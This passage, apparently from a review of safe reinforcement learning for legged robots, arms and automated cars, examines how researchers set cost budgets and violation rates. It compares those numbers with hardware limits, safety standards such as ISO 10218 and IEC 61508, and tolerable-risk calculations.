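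Ha and colleagues limited how far Minitaur's body could tilt forwards or backwards (pitch) and sideways (roll), because a fall can damage its motors and getting up again takes more than 12 seconds, which is longer than an episode. They used the same two angle limits on flat ground, a foam mattress and a rubber doormat.

Their constraint doesn't count violations. It uses the margin that remains at each step,

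$$f=\min\bigl(15^\circ-|\text{pitch}|,\;30^\circ-|\text{roll}|\bigr),$$

and requires the average margin to be at least zero. This is much looser than the zero budgets discussed earlier, because upright steps can make up for tilted ones. A robot with no roll that pitches by 5 degrees in half its steps and by 25 degrees in the other half has margins of 10 and −10, so it meets the constraint exactly.

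On flat ground, Minitaur learned to walk forwards and backwards in about an hour and a half, and in two of three runs nobody had to intervene. The evidence that the constraint reduced falls comes from simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times during training with the constraint and more than 100 times without it. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to even fewer falls, but finding that weight takes trial and error, which is impractical on a real robot.

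### From a motor specification to a training constraint

Kim and colleagues explain how they got from the hardware to a constraint. For the torque of Raibo's twelve joints, the steps are as follows:

1. The motor specification gives the range of torque for each joint. Training software can read it from the robot's description file.
2. At each step, every joint outside its range adds 1/12 to the cost, so the cost is the fraction of joints outside their range.
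3. The average cost per step may be at most 0.025.
4. Training divides this rate by $1-\gamma$ to get a discounted budget. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, for example, the budget would be 2.5.

The physical justification stops at step 3. Kim and colleagues explain that a rate of zero would keep the robot away from undesirable events completely, but is hard to achieve when actions and outcomes are random, so they chose a small number. That number, 0.025, does not follow from any motor specification. They use the same value for joint angles, joint speeds, body posture and contact between the robot's body and the ground.

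Safety Gym's budget of 25 for a 1,000-step episode works out to a rate of 0.025 per step. Kim and colleagues don't connect the two in their explanation, and the match may be a coincidence.

The torque constraint is also less strict than it looks. Each joint counts for only a twelfth of the cost, so one joint, such as a knee, could exceed its torque range in 30 per cent of steps and the robot would still meet the constraint if the other eleven never did. Body contact has a cost of 1, so the robot may touch the ground with its trunk or thighs in only 2.5 per cent of steps.

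In simulation, all seven robots finished with a torque cost of 0.004 or less, so their policies would have met a torque threshold six times as strict. The reward also discouraged high torque, and the algorithm applies a penalty that grows as any cost approaches its threshold. Joint-angle costs were closer to the threshold, between 0.011 and 0.019.

Kim and colleagues then checked the constraints on the real Raibo, using about 25 minutes of sensor data from outdoor walks. The costs were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque, all well below 0.025. The torque figure means that at least one joint was outside its torque range for a total of 3 to 36 seconds, depending on how many joints were outside at once. They checked only these three constraints because the robot's sensors measure those quantities directly.

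Kim and colleagues set some of the other limits by judgement. For Atlas, a two-legged robot that they trained only in simulation, they used online videos of the robot walking to help set the range of the hip joints, and based the thresholds for unwanted body motion and slipping feet on training logs. They also constrained the gait, allowing the feet to depart from the planned rhythm a quarter of the time. A gait is usually a preference rather than a hardware limit, and *LoComposition* (2026) explicitly separates the two, leaving out gait targets and using constraints only for hardware limits.

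Kim and colleagues argue that constraints are easier to set than reward weights because their numbers have physical meanings. In a small example, they needed three attempts to get acceptable walking with constraints and nine by tuning reward weights. The argument is convincing for a torque range or a foot clearance of 10 centimetres. It is weaker for the permitted rate, since even an engineer who knows the motor well can't tell whether 0.025 is too high.

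### A penalty in place of a permitted rate

Chane-Sane and colleagues also start from a maximum probability of violation, but their method never gives that probability a value. Instead, each violation during training carries a chance of cutting off the rewards the robot could still have earned. If $c$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds a limit, the chance is

$$\delta=p^{\max}\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{c^{\max}}\right),$$

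where $c^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest excess in recent batches and $p^{\max}$ is a cap that the experimenter chooses. When the robot breaks several limits at once, the largest chance applies.

Suppose the chance of losing future rewards is capped at 25 per cent, and a joint applies 3.5 newton metres (Nm) against a limit of 3 Nm. If the largest recent excess is 2 Nm, the chance is about 6 per cent. If the largest excess later shrinks to 0.5 Nm, the same torque carries a 25 per cent chance. The robot therefore remains under pressure to reduce violations as it improves, but nobody has to decide how much violation is acceptable at the end of training.

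The caps depend on what the robot can learn as well as on what might break. Knee or body collisions and excessive foot forces have a cap of 1. Torque limits protect the actuators, but their cap rises only from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set every cap to 1, learning failed completely, which they explain by saying that such strict enforcement kept the robot from exploring.

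Chane-Sane and colleagues' torque limit of 3 Nm is close to a hardware figure. *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research* (2019), which they cite for Solo-12's hardware, gives a maximum joint torque of 2.7 Nm at a current of 12 amperes. Their limit is about 11 per cent higher, and they don't show a calculation. Solo-12 may allow a higher current, or they may have rounded up.

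The experiment measured torque on the real robot, with 40 attempts at each obstacle. A version of the policy rewarded for following the commanded speed succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts, with at least one joint over the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A version that treated the commanded speed as a further constraint succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts but had at least one joint over the limit 1.7 per cent of the time. To choose between them, an operator would need to know how much damage the additional overload does, which the experiment did not measure.

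These percentages can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' results, because Chane-Sane and colleagues count any moment when at least one joint is over its limit, whereas Kim and colleagues average over the joints. By the stricter count, Raibo's torque cost of 0.002 could be from 0.2 to 2.4 per cent.

A designer could in principle also derive the permitted amount from the hardware. Motor manufacturers often give a torque that the motor can sustain continuously and a higher peak for brief use. If a motor could safely exceed its continuous rating for one second in every twenty, a designer could permit violations 5 per cent of the time, as long as the robot spread them out. None of the four works includes such a calculation.

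### Does a smaller margin get a stricter rate?

*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives three numbers for each constraint on ANYmal-C, another four-legged robot: the physically infeasible level, the limit used in training and the permitted violation rate. The experiment was only in simulation, but it shows how the three numbers relate. The last column gives the violation rate of PPO trained without constraints.

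| Quantity | Infeasible level | Training limit | Permitted rate | Unconstrained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint deviation | 0.6 rad | 0.5 rad | 1% | 8.3% |
| Joint speed | 8 rad/s | 6 rad/s | 0.1% | 0.40% |
| Joint torque | 80 Nm | 75 Nm | 0.005% | 0.014% |

The limits clearly come from the hardware, and each is set with a margin below the infeasible level. Ding and colleagues don't explain the permitted violation rates, which differ by a factor of 200. The rates don't consistently get stricter as the margins shrink, though that would be a reasonable way to set them. Torque has the smallest margin, 6 per cent, and the strictest rate. But joint deviation has a smaller margin than joint speed (17 against 25 per cent), and its permitted rate is ten times as high.

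The rates follow the behaviour of unconstrained PPO more closely. The permitted rate is lower for limits that PPO broke less often, and each rate is between 12 and 36 per cent of PPO's own. A rate of 1 per cent for torque would have had no effect, since PPO exceeded the torque limit only 0.014 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues may have chosen the rates so that every constraint would bind, though they don't say so. They say their set-up follows an earlier study, so some of the numbers may come from there.

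Training sometimes failed to meet stricter rates, which went down to 0.001 per cent for torque. These failures suggest a practical lower bound on the permitted rate, though a better algorithm might get below it.

Recent papers on other machines also tune how strictly training enforces a limit. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), which includes tests on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, compares several values of a parameter that controls this strictness. It keeps the value 2 because this gives few violations without making the robot follow speed commands less accurately. A second parameter sets how close the robot can get to a limit before the penalty begins. Starting the penalty at 90 instead of 70 per cent of the limit raised violations of the upper-body acceleration limit from 0.10 to 0.16 per cent, and starting it at 50 per cent made training collapse.

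A limit can have a concrete physical reason even when training enforces it gradually. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) limits current because too much makes the robot shut down, and limits landing speed because landing too fast can fracture it. Training begins with only the joint-angle limits and adds the others later, because enforcing them all from the start might stop the robot from making progress before it had learned the stunt.

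*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) separates hard constraints from soft ones for a robot that walks and handles objects. Over 5,000 evaluation episodes, apparently simulated, the policy never broke a hard constraint, but it broke a soft limit on velocity 11.58 per cent of the time. The paper says such violations are expected because the penalty is capped, and it attributes part of the figure to a conflict between the limit and the commanded speeds. An engineer could have spotted that conflict before training by comparing the limit with those speeds.

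### Violations in simulation and on the robot

A policy can break its limits more often on a real robot than in simulation. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports that a learned policy on its own exceeded torque limits 3.14 times per second in simulation, while on the real robot it broke limits, mostly torque limits, 10.04 times per second. A permitted violation rate checked only in simulation could therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

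Raibo's torque cost also rose, from 0.001 in simulation to 0.002 outdoors, although rounding makes the size of the increase uncertain. It stayed far below the threshold of 0.025, so the generous threshold helped here. Raibo could have met a threshold of 0.0015 in simulation but would have exceeded it outdoors. Experimenters could sensibly allow for this kind of gap when setting a training threshold, but they would first have to measure it.

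Tests on hardware are often too short to confirm a low failure rate. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) tested several energy limits on a real Franka arm that moved through a maze while touching its walls. With the paper's controller, which bounds the energy the robot can put into its surroundings, the arm broke no force or energy constraint. But each setting had only three runs, and a policy that fails half the time would complete three runs without a failure one time in eight.

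Training on a physical robot avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but any violations during learning then happen on the real machine. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which includes learning on a real four-legged robot, states that nobody has yet guaranteed near-zero violations during learning.

### Limits without a budget

Some systems don't need a budget because they don't permit any violation. A controller between the policy and the motors changes any command that would break a limit. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) does this for a UR3e arm that plugs in industrial connectors. The force limit starts from a fixed hardware bound and shrinks once the arm touches something, so that a command that was harmless in free space can't crush a part. The policy can explore freely, and the limit applies from the first day of training.

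*Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enforces joint-angle limits in the same way, both in simulation and on the robot, to stop parts of a leg from hitting each other. These limits follow from the leg's geometry, and the paper doesn't loosen them by permitting some rate of violation. In training, it also caps torque at 10 Nm for walking, 12 Nm for controlling the body in flight and the motors' full torque for jumping. Only the jumping cap is a motor limit, and the other two reflect how much torque each task needs.

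An engineer can also change limits of this kind without retraining. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025), a controller kept a walking robot's hip within whatever range the engineer had set. The hip hit its mechanical stops if no range was set, and the robot couldn't reach the desired speed if the range was too narrow. The engineer still has to trade safety against performance, but the limit is an angle, so the engineer can compare it with the position of the stops.

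Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, carry the physical reasoning furthest, though only in simulation. They object that a budget lets a robot trade excess force against progress on its task. For inserting a peg with at most 5 newtons of force, they work as follows:

1. Calibration runs show how far the measured force can differ from the force that the controller calculates. They set aside 0.784 newtons for this, which leaves the controller 4.216.
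2. Further calibration shows that each additional metre per second of approach speed adds 201.7 newtons on impact. They allow 2 newtons for impact, so the peg may touch down at about 9.9 millimetres per second.
3. At every decision, the controller works out which commands keep to these limits and moves the policy's command to the nearest one.

Most of these numbers are in physical units, and an engineer could check them by measurement. The guarantee covers the force the controller calculates, and it holds only when some command satisfies all the limits at once. The 5 newtons are a task requirement that the method takes as given.

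Even these controllers don't always eliminate violations on a real machine. In the experiment where the learned policy broke limits ten times per second, adding a controller removed every violation in simulation, but the physical robot still sometimes exceeded its joint-speed limits.

The approach also depends on knowing how a command affects the quantity to be limited. A controller can cap torque because it commands torque, but it has no comparable formula for whether a robot will trip on a doormat. Data sheets also don't give an acceptable number of falls.

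## Does any reasoning about acceptable risk support the numbers?

An acceptable number of falls depends on what a fall damages, who is nearby and how much risk they would put up with. To justify a cost budget as a level of acceptable risk, a designer would need:

- a defined harm, such as a bruised ankle or a wrecked gearbox;
- the severity of that harm;
- the exposure, meaning how many hours the robot runs and how many people are within its reach;
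- a tolerable rate, such as one wrecked gearbox per 1,000 hours;
- someone entitled to set that rate, such as the robot's owner or, where other people could get hurt, a regulator.

The designer would also have to know how often a costly step leads to the harm, because most budgets count costly steps, not injuries.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a partial example from a Google patent. An automated car has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and it could move into the left lane to see better. The patent gives each bad outcome a magnitude and a probability and multiplies them:

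| Bad outcome | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

With these numbers, spoiling the right turn counts ten times as much as both collision risks combined. The method covers severity and probability, which is enough to choose between two manoeuvres. It doesn't set how much risk is tolerable over a year of driving, or show who chose the magnitude of 20,000 for a collision with an oncoming vehicle.

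### What do safety standards supply?

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, requires a risk assessment for each installation. The installer lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely the harm from each would be, and reduces the risks that are too high. The 2025 edition also includes the contact limits that ISO/TS 15066 introduced in 2016 for robots working beside people.

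ISO/TS 15066 lists maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body, based largely on when contact begins to hurt. The 2016 limits for a robot pressing on a person are 140 newtons for the hand and 65 newtons for the face. Researchers could use these limits in a cost function to determine which contacts count as unsafe at each step. The limits don't support a positive budget, because the robot is supposed to stay below them at all times.

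ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers robots that help people outside factories, such as mobile servants and machines that carry a person. It lists typical hazards and protective measures, but the manufacturer must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

IEC 61508 sets target failure rates for electronic safety functions, such as a circuit that stops a robot arm when someone opens a gate, according to their safety integrity level (SIL). The table gives each level's range for functions in frequent or continuous use, and the upper end of that range per 20-second episode.

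| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper end per 20-second episode |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $5.6\times10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | $5.6\times10^{-9}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | $5.6\times10^{-10}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $5.6\times10^{-11}$ |

These rates measure how often the safety function fails. An injury also requires someone to be in the way when it fails, so the rates can't simply replace a budget of 25.

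Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) by starting from a tolerable risk and working backwards, and this method is more useful here than the numbers. Suppose an unprotected robot would injure someone once in 10 years, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years. The protection has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. For a function that operates rarely, this corresponds to SIL 2. The tolerable rate comes from outside the calculation, for example from law or industry practice.

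*Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots* (Abbas, Mehak and colleagues, 2024) applies ISO 10218 and IEC 61508 to a robot arm that learned to grasp a cube. The researchers penalised collisions above 250 millimetres per second, a speed they took from ISO 10218. The standard sets that speed for manual control, when someone is programming or testing the robot from close by, so using it as a limit on collision speed is their own extension.

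They set no cost budget, and chose the size of the penalties by trying a range of values. A collision with the surroundings subtracts 5 units of reward, and exceeding the speed limit in a collision subtracts another 0.5. As in most of the experiments on physical robots, only the per-step limit comes from an outside source, not the strength of enforcement. Their training episodes also end if the contact force exceeds 100 newtons, which is below the ISO/TS 15066 limit for a hand but above the one for a face.

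To find the arm's safety integrity level, Abbas and colleagues estimate the probability that a safety function fails on demand as

$$\mathrm{PFD}\approx(1-P_{\text{safe}})\,(1-\mathrm{MTTF}),$$

where $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the long-run probability of being in a safe state and MTTF is the number of steps per failure. As printed, the formula can't work. With one failure in 1,000 steps, the second factor is −999, which makes the probability negative. They may have meant to use the reciprocal of MTTF. Even a corrected formula would grade the policy after training and wouldn't tell the designer what limit to train it under.

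According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the road vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF also don't define safety in a way that designers can use in a reward or objective function. The review criticises a reward design that penalises a minor bump at low speed as much as hitting pedestrians at high speed.

### Is 25 a saturation point?

The Safety Gym paper makes the strongest argument for budgets in the benchmark literature. Ray and colleagues start from system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards, and cite sources including NASA's safety requirements. They reason that making a system safe means reducing harm, and that engineers do this by keeping the system out of circumstances that lead to harm, which amounts to constraining its behaviour. The budget is supposed to mark the saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost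 further brings no useful gain in safety.

This is a good argument for using constraints, but it doesn't support any particular number. In system safety, engineers study the hazards before they set the limit. Ray and colleagues say their tasks are inspired by practical safety problems in robotics but don't simulate them exactly. The simulator doesn't model harm, so nobody could use these tasks to find out whether harm levels off at 25 steps.

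For some harms, reductions below a certain threshold bring little benefit. A motor running below its continuous rating can get rid of its heat indefinitely, so running it even cooler helps little. An engineer could find that threshold on a test bench. Collisions have no such threshold if each one has the same chance of injuring somebody, because halving the number of collisions then halves the expected number of injuries, however few collisions there were to begin with.

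Suppose each costly step has a 10 per cent chance of breaking something, independently of the others. The probability of at least one accident then levels off only after many costly steps, when an accident is already almost certain.

| Costly steps in an episode | Chance that something breaks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% |
| 25 | 93% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 1 | 10% |

With fragile objects, reducing the number of costly steps from 50 to 25 barely helps, but reducing it from 25 to 5 helps a great deal. Further reductions may therefore start to matter at around 25.

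Later researchers haven't treated 25 as the point where safety stops improving either. Li, Ruan and Geng used a budget of 5 for speeding on three robots. If 25 steps of speeding were as safe as 5, the stricter budget would only reduce reward.

More charitably, the argument could mean that the requirement has a saturation point even if the harm doesn't. A driver who keeps to the speed limit has fully met the legal requirement, although driving slower would be safer. A budget could work the same way if someone with the authority to set it had done so, but nobody with that authority set Safety Gym's budget of 25.

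### From a tolerable rate to a budget

A short calculation would justify a budget. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a robot's owner will tolerate one damaging collision per 1,000 hours, and an episode lasts 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps of 0.02 seconds.

1. There are 180 episodes in an hour, so there are 180,000 in 1,000 hours.
2. The robot may therefore average 1/180,000 damaging collisions per episode, or about 5.6 in a million.
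3. If the cost is 1 for each damaging collision and 0 otherwise, this is the budget.
4. If the cost counts costly steps instead, the budget is this number divided by the chance that a costly step does damage.

In symbols,

$$d=\frac{r\,h}{q},$$

where $r$ is the tolerable number of damaging collisions per hour, $h$ is the length of an episode in hours and $q$ is the chance that one costly step does damage. The budget depends heavily on $q$:

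| Chance that a costly step does damage | Budget in costly steps per episode |
|---|---|
| 2.2 in ten million | 25 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0056 |
| Certain | 0.0000056 |

With a budget of 25, the robot would take 4.5 million costly steps in 1,000 hours. That would match the owner's tolerance only if, on average, just one of those steps did damage, a chance of 2.2 in ten million per step. Such a low chance is conceivable if a costly step means crossing the outer edge of a generous safety margin, but hard to believe if it means hitting a pillar.

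The formula ignores that the chance of damage depends on speed and on what the robot hits, and that one collision can last many steps. If each contact lasted ten steps, a budget of 25 would allow 2.5 contacts per episode, and each contact could have a 2.2 in a million chance of doing damage. A designer could refine the calculation by giving each kind of contact its own value of $q$, which would also account for differences in severity that an average hides.

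Whether a collision rate is acceptable also depends on exposure, the total number of hours the robots operate. One damaging collision per 1,000 hours may seem rare to the owner of a single robot, but a fleet of 1,000 robots running at once would average one every hour.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that damage occurs in no more than 1 in 180,000 episodes, the robot would have to complete about 540,000 episodes without damage. That would take 3,000 hours, or 125 days without a break. If one damaging collision occurred, the test would have to grow to about 850,000 episodes. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy in CRAX over 128 episodes. That number is reasonable for estimating average cost, but 128 episodes without damage would show only that damage occurs in fewer than about 1 episode in 43.

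A good reason to set a budget on costly steps is that they happen often enough to measure, whereas damage may not happen once in a year of testing. If crash tests had established $q$, a few hundred episodes could be enough to check roughly whether the robot was within its budget. The benchmarks count costly steps but don't estimate $q$.

### Do any papers derive a budget from risk?

Some papers do part of the calculation by deriving a budget from a tolerated probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) limits the probability that an agent enters an unsafe state to δ, then rewrites the problem as a CMDP with a budget of δ.

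The robot incurs a cost of 1 the first time it fails and nothing after that, so without discounting, each episode's total cost is either 0 or 1. If 3 episodes in 1,000 contain a failure, the average cost is 0.003, which is also the probability of failure.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) makes the same connection and describes δ as "a small acceptable risk level". Its examples include crashes, falls by legged robots and bankruptcy. Such a budget is much easier to interpret than a budget of 25, because it is the probability of a named event. But δ is an input, so someone still has to decide whether it should be one in a hundred or one in a million.

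The conversion also fails if an episode's cumulative cost can exceed 1. *How to Learn from Risk* (2022), a paper on driving, describes its budget as a probability of constraint violations, but updates the multiplier using each episode's cumulative cost. If a car can violate a constraint several times in one episode, the average cost is the average number of violations per episode, not a probability.

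Driving papers often choose a plausible round number for the accident probability. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) uses one in a billion as an example and works out what it would mean for learning. An ordinary manoeuvre earns a reward between −1 and 1, and an accident earns −*r*. If accidents have probability *p*, they lower the average reward by *pr*, so *r* must be much larger than 1/*p* to influence the policy. With *p* at one in a billion, *r* must be much larger than a billion. The variance of the reward grows with $pr^2$, so it also exceeds a billion, and the algorithm can no longer distinguish good manoeuvres from bad ones.

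"Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving" concludes that safety should not depend on the learned part of the system. The car learns which maneuver to attempt, such as overtaking, and a planner with fixed hard constraints works out how to do it safely. The target accident probability affects this design, even though the paper assumes it instead of deriving it.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks possible paths for an automated car by how much they risk breaking each of several rules. In one example, the car may take a path if the probability of collision is at most 0.001. A car that took a 0.001 risk once a day would have a collision about every three years on average. The paper stresses that no path is best in general, because the ranking depends on the chosen measure of risk and the level regarded as acceptable.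 It suggests that stating these choices would help developers explain a car's decisions to regulators.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, limit the probability of a safety violation over a whole task or period of time. At each moment, their planner allows only as much risk as the remaining budget covers, and it always keeps a fallback plan for reaching a safe state within that budget. They ran it in simulation and on an autonomous truck. The planner can satisfy a desired bound, but the user has to supply it.

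Another option is to try a range of risk levels. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) tests safety budgets from 1 down to one in a billion, mostly on simulated trains. In one setting, reducing the budget from 0.1 to 0.001 cut the average number of crashes in training from 124 to 0.3 and lowered the return only from 10.2 to 9.4. In two other settings there were no crashes even with the loosest budget. An operator could learn from such a test that a strict budget lowers the return only slightly, which may make the exact choice less important. If a strict budget lowers the return a lot, the operator still needs to know how bad a crash would be.

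None of these papers calculates a training budget from a tolerable rate of harm, though other work in the field may.

### How much risk do existing numbers accept?

The calculation can also run backwards, from a number already in use to the risk it accepts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this for reward functions in driving. It compares three outcomes: the car stays parked, completes its trip, or crashes halfway. For some probability of success *p*, the reward function is indifferent between staying parked and driving:

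$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

where *G* is the total reward. Suppose staying parked earns 0, success earns 10 and a crash earns −90. Then *p* is 0.9, so the reward function favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in ten. For trips of 1 kilometre, this works out to one collision every 9.5 kilometres.

Nine of the published reward functions allowed this kind of analysis, and seven of them gave a higher total reward for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. Even the most cautious of the nine would rate a car as acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but the rest were for ordinary driving.

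These numbers are reward weights, not cost budgets, so they aren't evidence that a budget of 25 is equally lax. But they show that when researchers choose a number to make training work, it can end up far from any sensible level of risk. Researchers could check a constrained policy in a similar way, using the final Lagrange multiplier. If the multiplier settled at 0.5 and each goal earned a reward of 1, the policy would accept up to two costly steps to reach one more goal, which might alarm someone who knew what a costly step could do to a person.

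People usually defend lenient numbers by arguing that a severe penalty teaches the car not to move. The 2021 paper addresses this by setting the true penalty by real-world standards, starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the driving improves. Schedules that start with a loose cost budget and tighten it work much the same way, but so far they have ended at an arbitrary number.

To choose a better final budget, a designer would first need an acceptance criterion. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that criteria for automated driving include a number of deaths per year, a number of severe accidents per year, or an overall improvement in safety. It adds that comparing such criteria with a particular system's risk is not straightforward. To turn a limit on deaths per year into a budget, for example, someone has to estimate how many cars there will be, how far they will drive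 and how often a violation kills somebody.

It is easier to decide who may set the limit for cars than for most robots. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that authorities already set risk thresholds implicitly when they weigh danger against traffic flow in speed limits and rules on safe distances. Its planner has an explicit maximum acceptable risk, which the car may exceed only when every option does. For example, the car may not overtake a group of cyclists if that would exceed the maximum, because it can stay behind them. A warehouse or hospital robot could use the same rule, but there is no equivalent of a speed limit for how often it may bump into people.

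### Can people's judgements replace the number?

A designer could avoid choosing a number by showing people examples of a robot's behaviour and having an algorithm infer the limit from their judgements. Li, Ruan and Geng designed PbCRL to do this, arguing that real safety constraints are often too subjective or complicated to write down.

PbCRL learns from two kinds of label. One states which of two episodes is preferable, and the other states whether a single episode is safe. From these, a neural network learns a cost function whose total $\hat C$ should be negative for safe episodes and positive for unsafe ones. The predicted probability that an episode is safe is

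$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C}},$$

so a total of −2 means 88 per cent and a total of 2 means 12 per cent. The robot then trains under the constraint that the average learned cost is at most zero. The original budget no longer appears, because the labels contain it.

A network trained this way tends to underestimate the cost of the highest-cost episodes. PbCRL therefore pushes its estimates for unsafe episodes above a margin, set to 1 in the main experiments. On the goal task, where the true budget was 20, this lowered the final cost from 28 to 18.5 and the return only from 24.6 to 23.4.

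A program generated the labels for the robot and driving tasks from the simulator's true cost and the preset budget. On the goal task, an episode with 20 costly steps would be labelled safe and one with 21 unsafe. Li, Ruan and Geng say they simulated the human feedback, which they describe as standard practice because asking people in real time would be too expensive. Each method could use 20,000 labelling queries. Only a separate experiment on a language model used human judgements, taken from an existing data set about helpful and harmless answers.

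The robot experiments provide no evidence about what risks people find acceptable, and neither do the driving tasks. In the driving tasks, the budget was 0.1, and the car incurred costs for leaving the road, speeding or getting too close to other vehicles. The description of those tasks gives no reason for choosing 0.1, and the budget can't be converted into a collision rate because the cost combines different events.

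Labels from real people could improve on a preset budget because the cost learned from them could reflect severity without anyone having to assign weights. Someone watching a video would probably judge a robot that nudges a box differently from one that hits a child, even if both spent 25 steps in contact.

But people would judge single episodes, whereas the constraint applies to an average. Suppose half of a policy's episodes have a cost of 10 and the other half a cost of 30. The average is 20, so the policy meets a budget of 20, yet someone who considers anything above 20 unsafe would reject half of the episodes. Clearly safe episodes can also make up for unsafe ones when the cost is learned. A designer could follow the labels more closely by limiting the share of episodes that people call unsafe, but would then have to choose that share.

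Labelling also can't reveal much about rare harm. If a damaging collision happens once in 180,000 episodes, a set of 20,000 episodes has only about a one in ten chance of containing one. People could recognise behaviour that looks dangerous, but they would have to guess how often it leads to an injury. Their labels may also conflict, but PbCRL assumes that the feedback has no noise or inconsistency. If warehouse workers and their managers gave different labels, the designer would have to decide whose to use.

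### Were the budgets ever meant as risk limits?

Benchmark developers can reply that they never meant the budget as a level of acceptable risk. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, treat CRAX's adjustable bound as a way to make a task harder or easier. On this view, a budget of 25 is like the height of the bar in a high-jump competition, which has to separate good jumpers from weaker ones but needs no justification from outside the sport.

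The reply holds in a simulator, where exceeding a limit hurts nobody, but not when someone uses the number to decide how a real robot may behave. A policy trained to exceed a limit 2.5 per cent of the time may do so, whatever the researchers intended when they chose the number.

How much justification a cost budget needs on a real robot depends on who bears the risk. If the only likely damage is to the robot, its owner can accept a guessed budget and pay for the repairs. People who share a corridor with the robot haven't agreed to that guess and may not know that anyone made one.

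Wagner and colleagues prefer a budget of zero partly because a positive one encodes "an arbitrary notion" of acceptable risk. A budget of zero removes the need to choose a rate, but it is still a judgement about acceptable risk, and the strictest one possible. Societies don't apply it to road traffic, where they set speed limits above walking pace.

Researchers who want no safety violations may still have to choose an acceptable probability of one. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises cumulative budgets for accepting some violations and states that in autonomous driving "even one collision is unacceptable". It then settles for policies that stay safe at every step with high probability, because a complete guarantee is too ambitious. Someone has to decide how high that probability should be, and for a car that depends on how many trips it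 will make and how much harm a collision would cause.
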